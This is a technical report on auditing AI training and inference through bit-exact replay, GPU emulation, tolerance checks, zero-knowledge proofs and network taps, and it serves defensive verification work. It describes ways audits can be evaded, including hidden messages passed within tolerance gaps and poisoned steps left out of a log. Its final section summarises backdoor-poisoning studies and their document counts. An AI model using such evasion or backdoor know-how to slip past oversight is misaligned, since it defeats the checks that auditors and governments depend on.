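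The record contains the five entries on Cankaya's list: the hardware model, the exact weights, the division of work among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each forward pass. The division of work needs separate entries for reading prompts and generating answers, because a server may handle the two differently.

The first four entries rarely change while a server is running, so the log can store them once. The batch size takes one integer per pass. If the server reads some prompts and generates answers to others in the same pass, the log must also record the length of each text and the stage of each request. To check which tokens the server picked, the auditor also needs the text, the sampling settings and the random seed.

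### Repeated runs on rented GPUs

Cankaya tested vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library on rented GPUs with no determinism settings. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. With all five conditions fixed, repeated runs gave the same bits, both when the model processed a prompt and when it generated an answer. The check was more thorough in Transformers, where Cankaya could compare the model's internal numbers, than in vLLM, whose public interface returns only token probabilities.

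The individual card made no difference, since A100s from two cloud companies gave identical results. The number of other requests in a batch sometimes changed the results, but their text didn't. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, reading the prompt gave the same bits at every batch size tested. During generation, neighbouring batch sizes such as four and five occasionally gave the same bits.

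Kernels that unpack integer weights using atomic additions were the exception. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave identical results across repeated runs with the Marlin kernel, but the results diverged when Cankaya switched Marlin off and vLLM fell back on one of the atomic-addition kernels. The five entries are not enough to replay such a run.

Other experiments suggest that operators should test their own servers before relying on the list. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of inference, reports that 4 of 20 repeated runs on a GPU gave different tokens for the same input. Qi and colleagues had also seen a single request give varying answers on an H100. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), which studies models that turn text into vectors for search, mostly matches Cankaya's findings. Repeated runs were identical, and changing the batch size changed the bits. But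 in one 8-bit format, the results also depended on what the other inputs in the batch contained. That format uses a single scale for the whole batch, so a large number in one request changes how the others are rounded. An operator using it would have to log entire batches.

A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a draft proposal for verifying AI agreements, objects that exact replay has to work for every library and custom kernel at once, and that any update can break it without warning. This is a serious objection to replaying all of a company's computing. The problem is more manageable for a deployed model because the operator can archive and test each software version, as in training, though it would have to keep doing so for as long as it serves models.

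### Emulating a GPU on an ordinary processor

An auditor without the operator's type of GPU can imitate its rounding in software. This requires knowing how the GPU's tensor cores add numbers, which NVIDIA doesn't fully document. *Hawkeye* (MLSys 2026) describes a way to find the addition rules by running small multiplications on the chip, chosen so that their results depend on those rules.

One test measures how many digits the chip keeps by making it add 1, −1 and a tiny number. The tiny number survives only if the chip can hold it alongside the 1. On NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, 2⁻²⁴ survived and 2⁻²⁵ became zero. Further tests showed that the chip cuts off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

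Another test finds the order of addition by putting large numbers that cancel out in some positions and small numbers in the rest. If the final sum includes the small numbers in full, the chip must have added the large ones to each other first. Ampere chips add the running total and the first eight products, cut the result to 32 bits, and then add the other eight products. Hopper chips, such as the H100, add all sixteen products at once.

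The difference can change a result completely. Suppose the first product is 16,777,216 (2²⁴), the second is 1, the ninth is −16,777,216, and the rest are zero. On Ampere, the first group adds up to 16,777,217, which needs one more significant binary digit than the 32-bit format can hold, so the chip drops the 1. The ninth product then cancels the remaining 16,777,216, giving 0. On Hopper, the two large products cancel within the same sum, giving 1.

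*Hawkeye* reports that a CPU program following these rules matched the GPUs on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices.

Cankaya's emulator extends this to a whole forward pass. Its tensor-core arithmetic comes from similar studies, including *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), which refined its models until they matched the chips on ten million random values. The emulator also has to reproduce two other things.

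To reproduce the chip's approximation of functions such as exponentials, Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the GPU once and saved the outputs. The table for powers of two takes up 4 GB, and an auditor who has it can look up those values without the GPU.

The other is the order in which kernels combine the small multiplications into large ones. NVIDIA's matrix library picks a kernel for each matrix shape, with no pattern that Cankaya could find. But Cankaya could look up the library's choices, and compiled a catalogue of them. For the three weight shapes in one part of the test model, entries for hundreds of thousands of possible inputs take up only megabytes. All the catalogued kernels use one of four orders of addition. The emulator also has to round to 16 bits wherever the GPU does, and fuse a multiplication with an addition wherever NVIDIA's compiler did.

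Cankaya compared the emulator with real GPUs on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. In an attention block reading 4,000 tokens on an A100, all of the about 71 million intermediate numbers matched. The other main part of a layer, the feed-forward block, also matched on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 when the GPUs used kernels from NVIDIA's open CUTLASS library. With the standard matrix library, the emulator failed to match the GPU in one case, a 100-token text on an H100. The library selected a proprietary kernel that Cankaya hadn't modelled, and 37.9 percent of the numbers from one multiplication differed, typically by one or two units in the last place. There were no differences at 250 tokens and above.

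This is strong evidence that GPU rounding is predictable, but it covers only part of what an auditor would need. Qwen3-4B is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, whereas most leading models are mixtures of experts. Cankaya read the code of one mixture-of-experts model and found no arithmetic that the emulator lacks, but hasn't emulated any such model. The published comparisons also cover only reading a text in one pass. Generating one token at a time can use different kernels, which an auditor would also have to model.

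The emulator supports only NVIDIA chips. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) models the equivalent arithmetic for AMD chips from the MI100 to the MI300X. An AMD version therefore looks feasible, though someone would still have to model AMD's kernels and function approximations.

### Emulation for training

Cankaya's emulator doesn't cover the backward pass. Some common backward kernels use atomic additions, so an operator would first have to switch to deterministic kernels, as DeepSeek did.

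*Hawkeye* is more directly useful for training because it handles the matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation in the forward and backward passes, without slowing the operator down. But it leaves attention and training across many GPUs to future research, so an auditor can't yet use it to replay a complete training step of a language model.

*Hawkeye* is also slow. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor, whereas an A100 at its advertised peak speed would need less than a thousandth of a second. At the emulator's speed, the multiplications in one training step the size of Open-1B's would take about six months. The emulator is not optimized, and a version that runs on GPUs could be much faster.

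Emulation could already help settle disputes under Verde, where the referee recomputes at most one operation. With *Hawkeye*, a referee without a GPU could recompute a disputed multiplication of this size in under a minute, provided the referee knew how the kernel had ordered the work. Providers with the same type of GPU and deterministic kernels could then skip the much slower RepOps library.

### Rounding as evidence of hardware and software

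Because the exact output bits depend on the hardware and software, a match also supports the operator's account of which it used. If an operator reports one attention kernel and runs another, a replay with the reported kernel will usually produce different bits.

The evidence is weaker if the auditor replays the work on a different type of GPU without emulating the original. Cankaya measured how far various changes moved the results in such a replay, as a ratio to the difference caused by the GPU alone. A ratio near 1 means the auditor can't distinguish the change from the hardware difference.

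| Setting that differed | Reading a prompt | Generating an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the compressed weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention implementation | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Kernel for the same compressed weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each multiplication | 0.90 | – |

*How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, an earlier account of these experiments, explains the pattern. Using a different attention algorithm or weight format changes the calculation itself, while using a different batch size changes only the order of addition.

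Even an exact replay can't verify some facts about the original run. The H100 and H200 gave identical bits, so rounding can't show which of them the operator used. Batch-invariant kernels are useful to an auditor in other ways, but their results don't depend on batch size, so an operator could add unreported requests to a batch without changing the results of the reported ones. Cankaya suggests an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on whatever the parties want to verify.

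Rounding differences can show up in ordinary text. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38 percent on one combination of GPU and software, 50 percent on another and 56 percent on a third. They trained a classifier on the answers from 30 such combinations, using questions chosen to produce near-ties.

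At temperature zero, the classifier identified the serving engine, attention software and GPU type every time, and 113 questions were enough. At a temperature of 0.9, its average accuracy fell to 76 percent for the engine, 46 percent for the attention software and 58 percent for the GPU, compared with 25, 17 and 33 percent for guessing.

A customer could use this method to check whether a provider has the GPUs it advertises. The customer first needs examples from every candidate system, and Wimbauer and colleagues consider collecting them infeasible for proprietary systems such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Attackers could also use the method to find out that a server runs an engine with a known security hole.

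### The cost of auditing a deployed model

Cankaya estimates the cost of an audit from the traffic of OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many model providers and handles about 2 trillion tokens a day. An average request has about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of answer. A model does roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, checking 3,200 requests takes

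2 × (100 × 10⁹) × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

Recomputing a full day's traffic would take about 4 × 10²³ operations, so the audit needs about one hundred-thousandth as much computing as the traffic it covers. By the sampling formula, the audit would have a 0.96 probability of detecting misreporting if it affected 0.1 percent of requests. If it affected 0.01 percent, checking 32,000 requests would give the same probability.

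The 3,200 requests in this estimate come from 50 batches of 64, which matters because the formula assumes independent picks. If an operator falsified whole batches, for instance by leaving requests out of them, the auditor would really have only 50 picks, and the chance of finding a false one would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

The auditor could restore the 0.96 by picking 3,200 separate batches. That would take 64 times as much computing, but still only about 0.06 percent of the day's total.

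Recomputing the original sample would take 44 trillion operations per second for a day. That is about 5 percent of an H100's advertised peak, although the auditor would need several GPUs to hold the model, and they would run well below peak speed when generating text. Cankaya also argues that emulation on ordinary processors would be affordable. The raw arithmetic would occupy about three large server processors, and Cankaya allows at least ten times as many for emulation overhead.

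The allowance looks too small for current software. At the speed *Hawkeye* reports, a day's sample would occupy about 16,000 M4 Pro processors. Server processors are faster and the program could be improved, but auditing a service this large without GPUs would require a much better emulator.

A cryptographic proof would spare the auditor from repeating the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, checking a proof took 46 seconds and didn't require the weights. But producing one for a 70-billion-parameter model took the operator 13.9 hours per inference, and the proof covered only a random sample of the computation.

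Storage is cheap by comparison. At four bytes per token,

2 × 10¹² tokens × 4 bytes = 8 TB per day

or about 2.9 PB per year. A 32-byte hash for each request would add about 11 GB per day. According to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), the company was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products by May of that year. A log of those would grow by 12.8 PB a month, somewhat more than a thousand checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. Operators could reduce this by storing repeated text once, since each new message in a conversation usually sends the earlier ones to the model again. They would also have to protect the log, because it would contain everything their users wrote.

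The sample can only include requests that are in the log, so the auditor needs other evidence that the log is complete.

### What a tolerance leaves unchecked

An auditor who accepts small differences can use other GPUs and doesn't need to know the batch sizes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check, which needs only the text, the weights, the sampling settings and the random seed.

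Many servers pick a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. An auditor with the seed can generate the same random numbers, so if the server was honest, the auditor's totals differ from the server's only by rounding. The auditor runs the model once over the finished answer and, at each position, measures how far the total for the server's token falls below the highest total. Suppose the auditor gets 7.31 for "cat", 7.29 for "dog" and 4.10 for "fish". Rounding could explain the gap of 0.02 if the server chose "dog", but the gap of 3.21 for "fish" would be much harder to explain. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with that of honest servers.

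More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. On two 8-billion-parameter models, the check detected weights compressed to 4 bits or a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens. Storing the model's cached work in 8 bits instead of 16 was a subtler change that took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

Small deviations were harder to find on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model when the honest runs came from two types of GPU. After 10,000 tokens, the check could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0. It also failed to detect a simulated bug that replaced 1 percent of the token choices with an evenly random choice between the two most likely tokens. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect both deviations.

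Other statistics can fill some of these gaps. Giving more weight to rare large differences exposed the coin-toss bug even on mixed hardware, and measuring how improbable the chosen tokens were exposed the higher temperature. But the improbability measure is easy to evade if used alone. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its average improbability matched the original's, and the measure no longer detected the compression.

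For a faster check, the server can send a compressed copy of the model's internal numbers with each answer. This check detected 4-bit weights after as few as two tokens. But it shows only that the model could have processed that text, because an operator could write any answer and compute matching numbers afterwards. Cankaya's hash of one internal table has the same weakness. With either method, the auditor should also check the token choices against the seed.

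Tolerances work well for checking whether a provider serves the model it advertises. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to each of five companies serving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three companies' answers deviated more, but two of them used an older message template, which probably explained much of the difference. A provider could still cheat by serving the advertised model only at temperature zero.

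The remaining freedom matters more if the operator is trying to hide something. About a tenth of OpenRouter's tokens are in answers. If honest replays disagree on up to 2 percent of those, the auditor has to accept up to 4 billion mismatched token choices a day, which leaves room for the hidden messages that Cankaya is concerned about. Statistical checks can limit how much hidden information gets through but can't reduce it to zero.

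Setting a tolerance for each operation leaves less room for tampering than checking only the final text, but the tolerances have to be tight. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's outputs could be changed without exceeding such tolerances. When the tolerances were based on the worst rounding error the arithmetic allows, up to 2.4 percent of attempts on an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded. No attempts succeeded when the tolerances were based on measured differences between real GPUs, which were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. The attempts aimed at visible changes in the output, so they provide little evidence about hidden messages.

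A customer checking whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model can therefore accept small differences. Rival governments checking each other's data centers have better reason to insist on identical bits, but they would have to decide what to do about a mismatch. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 draft design for verifying agreements between such governments, points out that a failed comparison could come from cheating, a flipped bit or a fault in the auditor's software. It recommends that both sides test the system for false alarms beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

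## A proposal to verify pre-training from commitments and network records

A replay checks a log against itself. The auditor can confirm that the logged inputs lead to the logged outputs, but not that the operator did the work when it says it did, or that it logged all of its work. A log can be wrong in three ways that a replay may miss:

- **Altered records.** The operator changes an entry later. A hash published at the time would expose this.
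- **Records made up afterwards.** The operator trains a model one way and later writes a log of a more acceptable run. A hash of the made-up log, published late, would match it perfectly.
- **Omitted work.** Every entry is true, but some of the training isn't in the log.

Replaying a whole run from its random starting weights makes a log hard to fake, because a made-up log would have to lead to exactly the same finished model. Faking is easier when the auditor replays only a sample of the steps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, considers operators who join records of different runs into one. Almost every step would then replay correctly, and a random sample would probably miss the join. The paper suggests checking every part of the log with tests that need little computation, such as a test for sudden jumps in the weights. It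 also suggests choosing the starting weights and the order of the data at random, in a way the auditor can verify.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes combining commitments, records of network traffic and cryptographic proofs to try to address all three failures without showing the auditor the model. The proposal is a design with cost estimates, and most of it hasn't been built yet.

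### Fixing the record before and during training

Before training, the operator writes a specification that lists every operation in a training step, along with the number formats, the order of addition, the way GPUs exchange data and the rule for choosing batches. It keeps the specification secret but publishes

H( H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(starting weights) )

Here H is a cryptographic hash, ‖ joins values end to end, and each root is the top of a Merkle tree. Publishing this value commits the operator to all three.

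The auditor then picks random examples from the committed dataset. The operator runs one training step on them and proves that the result follows from the specification and the starting weights. The operator couldn't have prepared the answer, because it didn't know which examples the auditor would pick when it made the commitment. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the genesis proof.

The genesis proof doesn't show that the starting weights were random, so an operator could commit to weights it had already trained and leave the earlier training out of the log. The proposal leaves this problem to a later version. Open-1B's starting weights, by contrast, come from a generator that any auditor can rerun.

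During training, the GPUs hash six tables of numbers per layer at every step, and the operator publishes the hashes in a chain that fixes their order. But the operator supplies all of these hashes and could compute a consistent set for a run that never took place on the declared cluster.

The proposal therefore adds network taps, devices that hash the traffic on the cables between machines. In ordinary large-scale training, the machines exchange data at every step, so the taps can be used to count the steps the cluster ran. If the log lists 100,000 steps and the taps counted 110,000, 10,000 are missing from the log. To check content as well, the operator replays a step, reconstructs the messages the machines sent, and shows that they match the tap's hash. This check works only if training is deterministic.

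The taps can't capture traffic between GPUs inside one machine. Nobody has a stable way to match the bytes on a cable to the tables in the log, either, because NVIDIA's communication library cuts tables into pieces and sends partial sums in a format that varies with its settings. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a modified library, an added layer of software that writes a standard copy for the tap, or a special mode supported by NVIDIA.

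The auditor commits to a secret random number before training and reveals it only after signing the end of the record. This number determines which steps, layers and entries to check. The operator therefore can't put false steps where it knows the auditor won't look, and the auditor can't change the selection later.

The operator must still have the data when the auditor reveals the selection. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the weights take 810 GB per step in a 16-bit format, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 TB and keeping 100,000 would take 81 PB. The alternatives are to recreate old states from checkpoints, or to divide the run into windows and finish checking each one before deleting its data. If the operator can't produce the data for a selected step, it fails the audit, and the auditor doesn't pick another step.

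The 81 TB figure is probably too low because it covers only the weights, and proving a weight update also requires the optimizer state. At 8 to 12 bytes per parameter for the full training state, 100 steps would take 324 to 486 TB.

### Proving a step without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Here, the operator proves that it has numbers that match the published hashes and follow from each other by the committed procedure.

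Suppose one row of a layer's input is (2, 3), one column of its weights is (4, 5), and the logged output is 23. A public checking program confirms that these numbers belong to the committed tables and that

2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23

The operator runs this program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. The software turns the run into equations between secret numbers. It encodes them so that one false equation would make most of the encoding wrong, and reveals the encoding at a few unpredictable points, with random masking to hide the numbers. The auditor receives a proof of about 200 KB and can check it on a laptop in milliseconds. The proof shows that the sum was right without revealing any of the five numbers.

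Earlier systems of this kind convert a model to whole-number arithmetic, in which sums are exact, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead split each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, and add equations that describe the rounding. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations.

The cost model adds one product at a time and rounds each result to the nearest representable number, whereas NVIDIA's tensor cores add products in groups and cut off the extra digits. An honest operator's proofs would fail unless the equations followed the chip's actual arithmetic. Existing GPU emulators show that this is possible, but the equations would differ for each type of chip, and the amount of computation they would require is unknown. The proposal lists adapting the proofs to different chips as an open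 problem.

Checking every multiplication in a step would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ equations. The proof instead checks 4,605 random entries from each large matrix multiplication, which reduces the total to 2.6 × 10¹³. If 1 percent of a matrix is wrong, the chance of missing it is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

Small changes are much harder to catch. A typical output matrix in the cost estimate has about 34 million entries, so the check would find a single wrong entry about once in 7,300 attempts. Nobody has established how small a deviation an operator could usefully exploit.

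As in an ordinary replay, sampling steps is likely to miss false ones if they are rare. If 1 percent of the steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000, the chance of missing all the false ones is about 0.004 percent. If only one step out of 100,000 is false, the chance of missing it is 99 percent.

Besides the genesis proof and the proofs of individual steps, the design includes promises that the operator makes before training and then has to keep. For example, it could commit to a maximum amount of computing. Each step's proof would then include a running total:

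total after step t = total after step t − 1 + operations in step t ≤ declared maximum

This would suit rules such as the EU AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and currently relies on what operators report. An operator could also promise that a public classifier would flag no more than a certain share of the training data.

Some large violations would take only a few checks to detect. If an operator secretly trained on twice as much data as it had committed to, half of the inputs would come from outside the committed dataset. Checking seven random inputs would expose this with probability 1 − 2⁻⁷, or about 99 percent.

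### Costs that nobody has tested

The table gives Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimates for a 405-billion-parameter model that costs $100 million to train.

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% of the run | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with 8 GPUs |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% of the run | Assumes a faster version of an existing kernel |
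| Proof of one full step | $14,000, or 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Calculated |
| 10,610 proofs, most covering a single operation | $326,000, or 0.33% of the run | Calculated |

The measurements of determinism don't cover runs that split matrix multiplications among the GPUs in a machine, as large runs often do. Those GPUs have to add their partial results together, and for large sums the deterministic settings tested cut the bandwidth between GPUs by 64 to 89 percent. A custom kernel might avoid most of that loss, but nobody has written one for this system.

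The price of a full-step proof looks far too low for a large run. The calculation covers 2,048 tokens, whereas even Open-1B typically used 4.72 million tokens per step. The gradient for each weight is a sum over all of them. The model has 126 layers with seven large weight matrices each, or 882 in total, so checking 4,605 gradient entries per matrix would take

882 × 4,605 × 4.72 million × 90 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁵ equations

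That is about 66 times the estimate for the whole step. The auditor could check only parts of each sum, but this would add another layer of sampling.

The proofs are the biggest uncertainty. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's complete backward pass in native floating point, even for a model with a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their riskiest milestone and say failure would force them to redesign the protocol. They list 13 open problems and estimate that a proof of concept is about 36 months away. In *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a Manifund funding request for follow-up work, a co-author describes the experiments and prototypes as still to come.

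The 36-month estimate seems optimistic for today's leading models because the design covers only dense models in pre-training at a single site. It would need extensions to cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4, reinforcement learning, and training across several data centers.

### Whom the auditor has to trust

Network taps are one of several ways to tie a log to events outside the operator's control.

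| Method | What it adds | Whom or what the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Outside timestamp | The record existed by a certain time | Whoever keeps the public record |
| Records signed by secure chips | A particular chip ran particular software | The chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages the keys |
| Network tap | The machines exchanged particular data | The tap, its seals and the inspection of the cables |
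| Accounting for chip-hours | The declared work explains most of the available computing | The meters, the list of chips and the estimate of their efficiency |

Timestamps are the easiest to add. An operator can send each hash to a public ledger or several independent record keepers. This shows only that the record was made by that date. To establish the earliest date it could have been made, the auditor can supply a fresh random number that affects the computation, for example by determining the order of the data. Even with both dates, the record may be incomplete.

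With signed records, the chip issues a certificate for each job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how a chip could use secure boot, which allows only approved system software to start, and keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued. If the counter read 500 and the operator presented 499 certificates, one would be missing.

The weakness of signed records is the chip's own security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such security technologies from Intel and AMD. Designers can't fix some hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Rival governments may also distrust each other's chip makers. These are good reasons for an international agreement not to rely on signed records alone, though such records may be enough for a customer who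 already trusts the manufacturer.

With its own tap, an auditor doesn't have to rely on the GPU maker, but the operator will want assurance that the tap isn't a spying device. Both sides could agree on a simple open design, take apart randomly chosen taps, and keep the taps off the internet. The proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also allows a programmable network card to do the hashing. This is easier to install, but the auditor then has to trust the card's maker and software.

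Speed is a practical obstacle for both. At 100 GB per second, traffic would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so a tap has to hash the data as it passes or keep only a sample. One current NVIDIA network card can hash about 10 GB per second. A tap also can't match encrypted traffic to the log unless the operator shares the keys with a protected checking system.

### Accounting for the chips' time

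Taps between machines can miss work inside a single machine, so the auditor also needs to know whether the log explains how the chips spent their time. Power meters can show how long each chip was active. The auditor compares this with the time the declared work should have taken:

expected chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves, is hard to know exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on H100s. An H100 can do about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per hour at peak, so the run should have taken about 21 million chip-hours at 50 percent utilization, or 26 million at 40 percent.

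If the auditor assumes 40 percent and the operator reaches 50, the operator could use about 5 million chip-hours for undeclared work, enough to train Open-1B about 150 times. If the auditor assumes 50 percent, an honest operator that reaches only 40 will seem to be hiding 5 million chip-hours.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends assuming high utilization and, if necessary, helping honest operators reach it. The auditor could also compare the pattern of power use with the one expected from the declared work. Both methods need more testing, and neither is likely to catch small omissions. The auditor also has to replay some of the declared work, because an operator could otherwise cover an omission by declaring jobs it never ran.

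None of these methods can detect a data center that the operator hasn't declared. To find one, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests tracking chips from the factory onwards. Its six layers of verification also include whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence, alongside secure chips, network taps and sensors such as power meters. Large projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. The published contributor lists for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini name 287, 529 and 1,254 people respectively. But staff can stay silent out of loyalty or fear, and AI may reduce the number of people a project needs.

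### Auditing without giving away the model

An ordinary replay gives the auditor the weights, the code and the training data. Few operators would hand these to a competitor or a foreign government, so an audit may depend on keeping them secret.

One option is to run the checks in a secure room, on computers that the auditor supplies and guards so that it doesn't have to trust the operator's. The operator guards the room and controls what leaves it, perhaps only the word "pass" or "fail", so it doesn't have to trust the auditor with its secrets. But a bit-exact replay needs the operator's type of GPU or an emulator of it. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that emulation takes about 10,000 times the resources of normal operation, which would limit it to very small checks.

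Human auditors may need to see intermediate results to decide what to test next, and they could later reveal them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions physically isolating auditors who volunteer for this, citing a 2025 Oxford Martin report by Harack and colleagues. An AI auditor would be easier to contain because someone could erase its memory afterwards, but it might not be reliable enough.

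Using the operator's own machines under supervision is simpler, because they already have the right GPUs and software and the weights stay where they are. The auditor chooses the steps and watches the replay, but has to consider whether the machines are running the computation or returning stored answers. Repeating a few operations on independent hardware would make the replay harder to fake.

Confidential computing could help with supervised audits. It lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined for safety evaluations. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a verification workshop, says current versions offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are typically impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

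Audits of deployed models also have to protect users' data. The operator could keep logs for only a few days, or let large customers store their own. It could also give the auditor hashes of all the records, let the auditor choose a small sample from the hashes, and delete the records that weren't chosen.

Zero-knowledge proofs would protect secrets best. In the proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor sees only hashes, proofs and general facts such as the number of layers and the length of the run, and never the weights, data or full specification. The auditor has to trust the cryptography and the public checking program instead, and that program needs careful review because a missing equation could let a false statement pass.

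Secrecy also makes failures harder to investigate. An honest operator's proof could fail because of a chip error or a mistake in the specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a hardware error every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, far more often than ByteDance detected. To find out why a proof failed, the auditor might have to look at the numbers the proof was meant to hide.

An auditor who can read the training data can follow up anything that looks suspicious. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor can test the data only for properties that someone has already written into a program.

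## A backdoor of 250 documents: what an audit by replay would find

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual string of characters. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so they usually miss the backdoor. A dishonest operator can plant a backdoor by training the model on poisoned documents, and an outsider can plant one by getting such documents into the training data. Backdoors are a demanding test for a replay audit because very few poisoned documents may be enough to create one.

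Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models to find out how few poisoned documents are needed to install a backdoor. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and larger models got proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and repeated each run with three random seeds. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the training data.

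Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the study didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

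*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that harmful behaviours need more poisoned documents. The researchers poisoned models' pre-training data with a backdoor meant to make them run an attacker's command, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer. With 0.1 percent of the pre-training data poisoned (about half a million documents), the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts for one type of trigger, and on 10.5 percent for another. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the less effective trigger, the figure was 1.4 percent, in a single run. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests.

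Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor got stronger as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite for a milder effect, a preference for one company over another. After fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 percent of the preference, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15 percent. The studies differ in the behaviour, the later training and the measure of success, so it is too early to say how large models would respond. For an audit, it is safer to assume that 250 documents can matter.

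### Undeclared documents

In this example, a training run has 85,000 steps, slightly more than Open-1B's, and the operator committed to its log in advance. The auditor picks 1,000 steps at random and replays each from its recorded state.

Suppose the operator keeps the 250 documents out of the declared dataset and slips one into each of 250 steps. Replaying any of those steps gives different weights, because the declared batch doesn't contain the extra document. The chance of picking at least one of them is

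1 − (1 − 250/85,000)^1000 ≈ 0.95

On average, the sample would contain about three altered steps. An auditor who found three mismatches in 1,000 steps would estimate around 250 in the whole run, far more than the 11 or so chip errors expected in a large honest run based on ByteDance's figures. But about 15 percent of audits would find only one altered step, which the operator could blame on a faulty chip.

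If all 250 documents go into a single step, the chance falls to about 1.2 percent, as in the Open-1B example. They would easily fit, since their 420,000 tokens are about 9 percent of a typical Open-1B batch.

But the model probably would not learn the backdoor from one step. Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive updates. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a more extreme case in fine-tuning. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 15,000 poisoned examples alone never showed the planted behaviour, but 2,500 poisoned examples mixed with 97,500 clean ones produced it 92 percent of the time, in one run. Open-1B's training also capped the size of the gradient at every step, which limits how far any one batch can move the weights.

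An operator could also edit the weights directly between two steps, without relying on data. The auditor's chance of catching that is also 1.2 percent. The table shows how this chance depends on the number of altered steps.

| Altered steps out of 85,000 | Chance of detection with 1,000 random replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 80,750 |
| 10 | 11% | 22,000 |
| 50 | 45% | 4,900 |
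| 250 | 95% | 1,000 |
| 2,500 | almost 100% | 100 |

A backdoor that needs thousands of documents is therefore hard to hide from replay if the operator has to spread the documents out and does not declare them.

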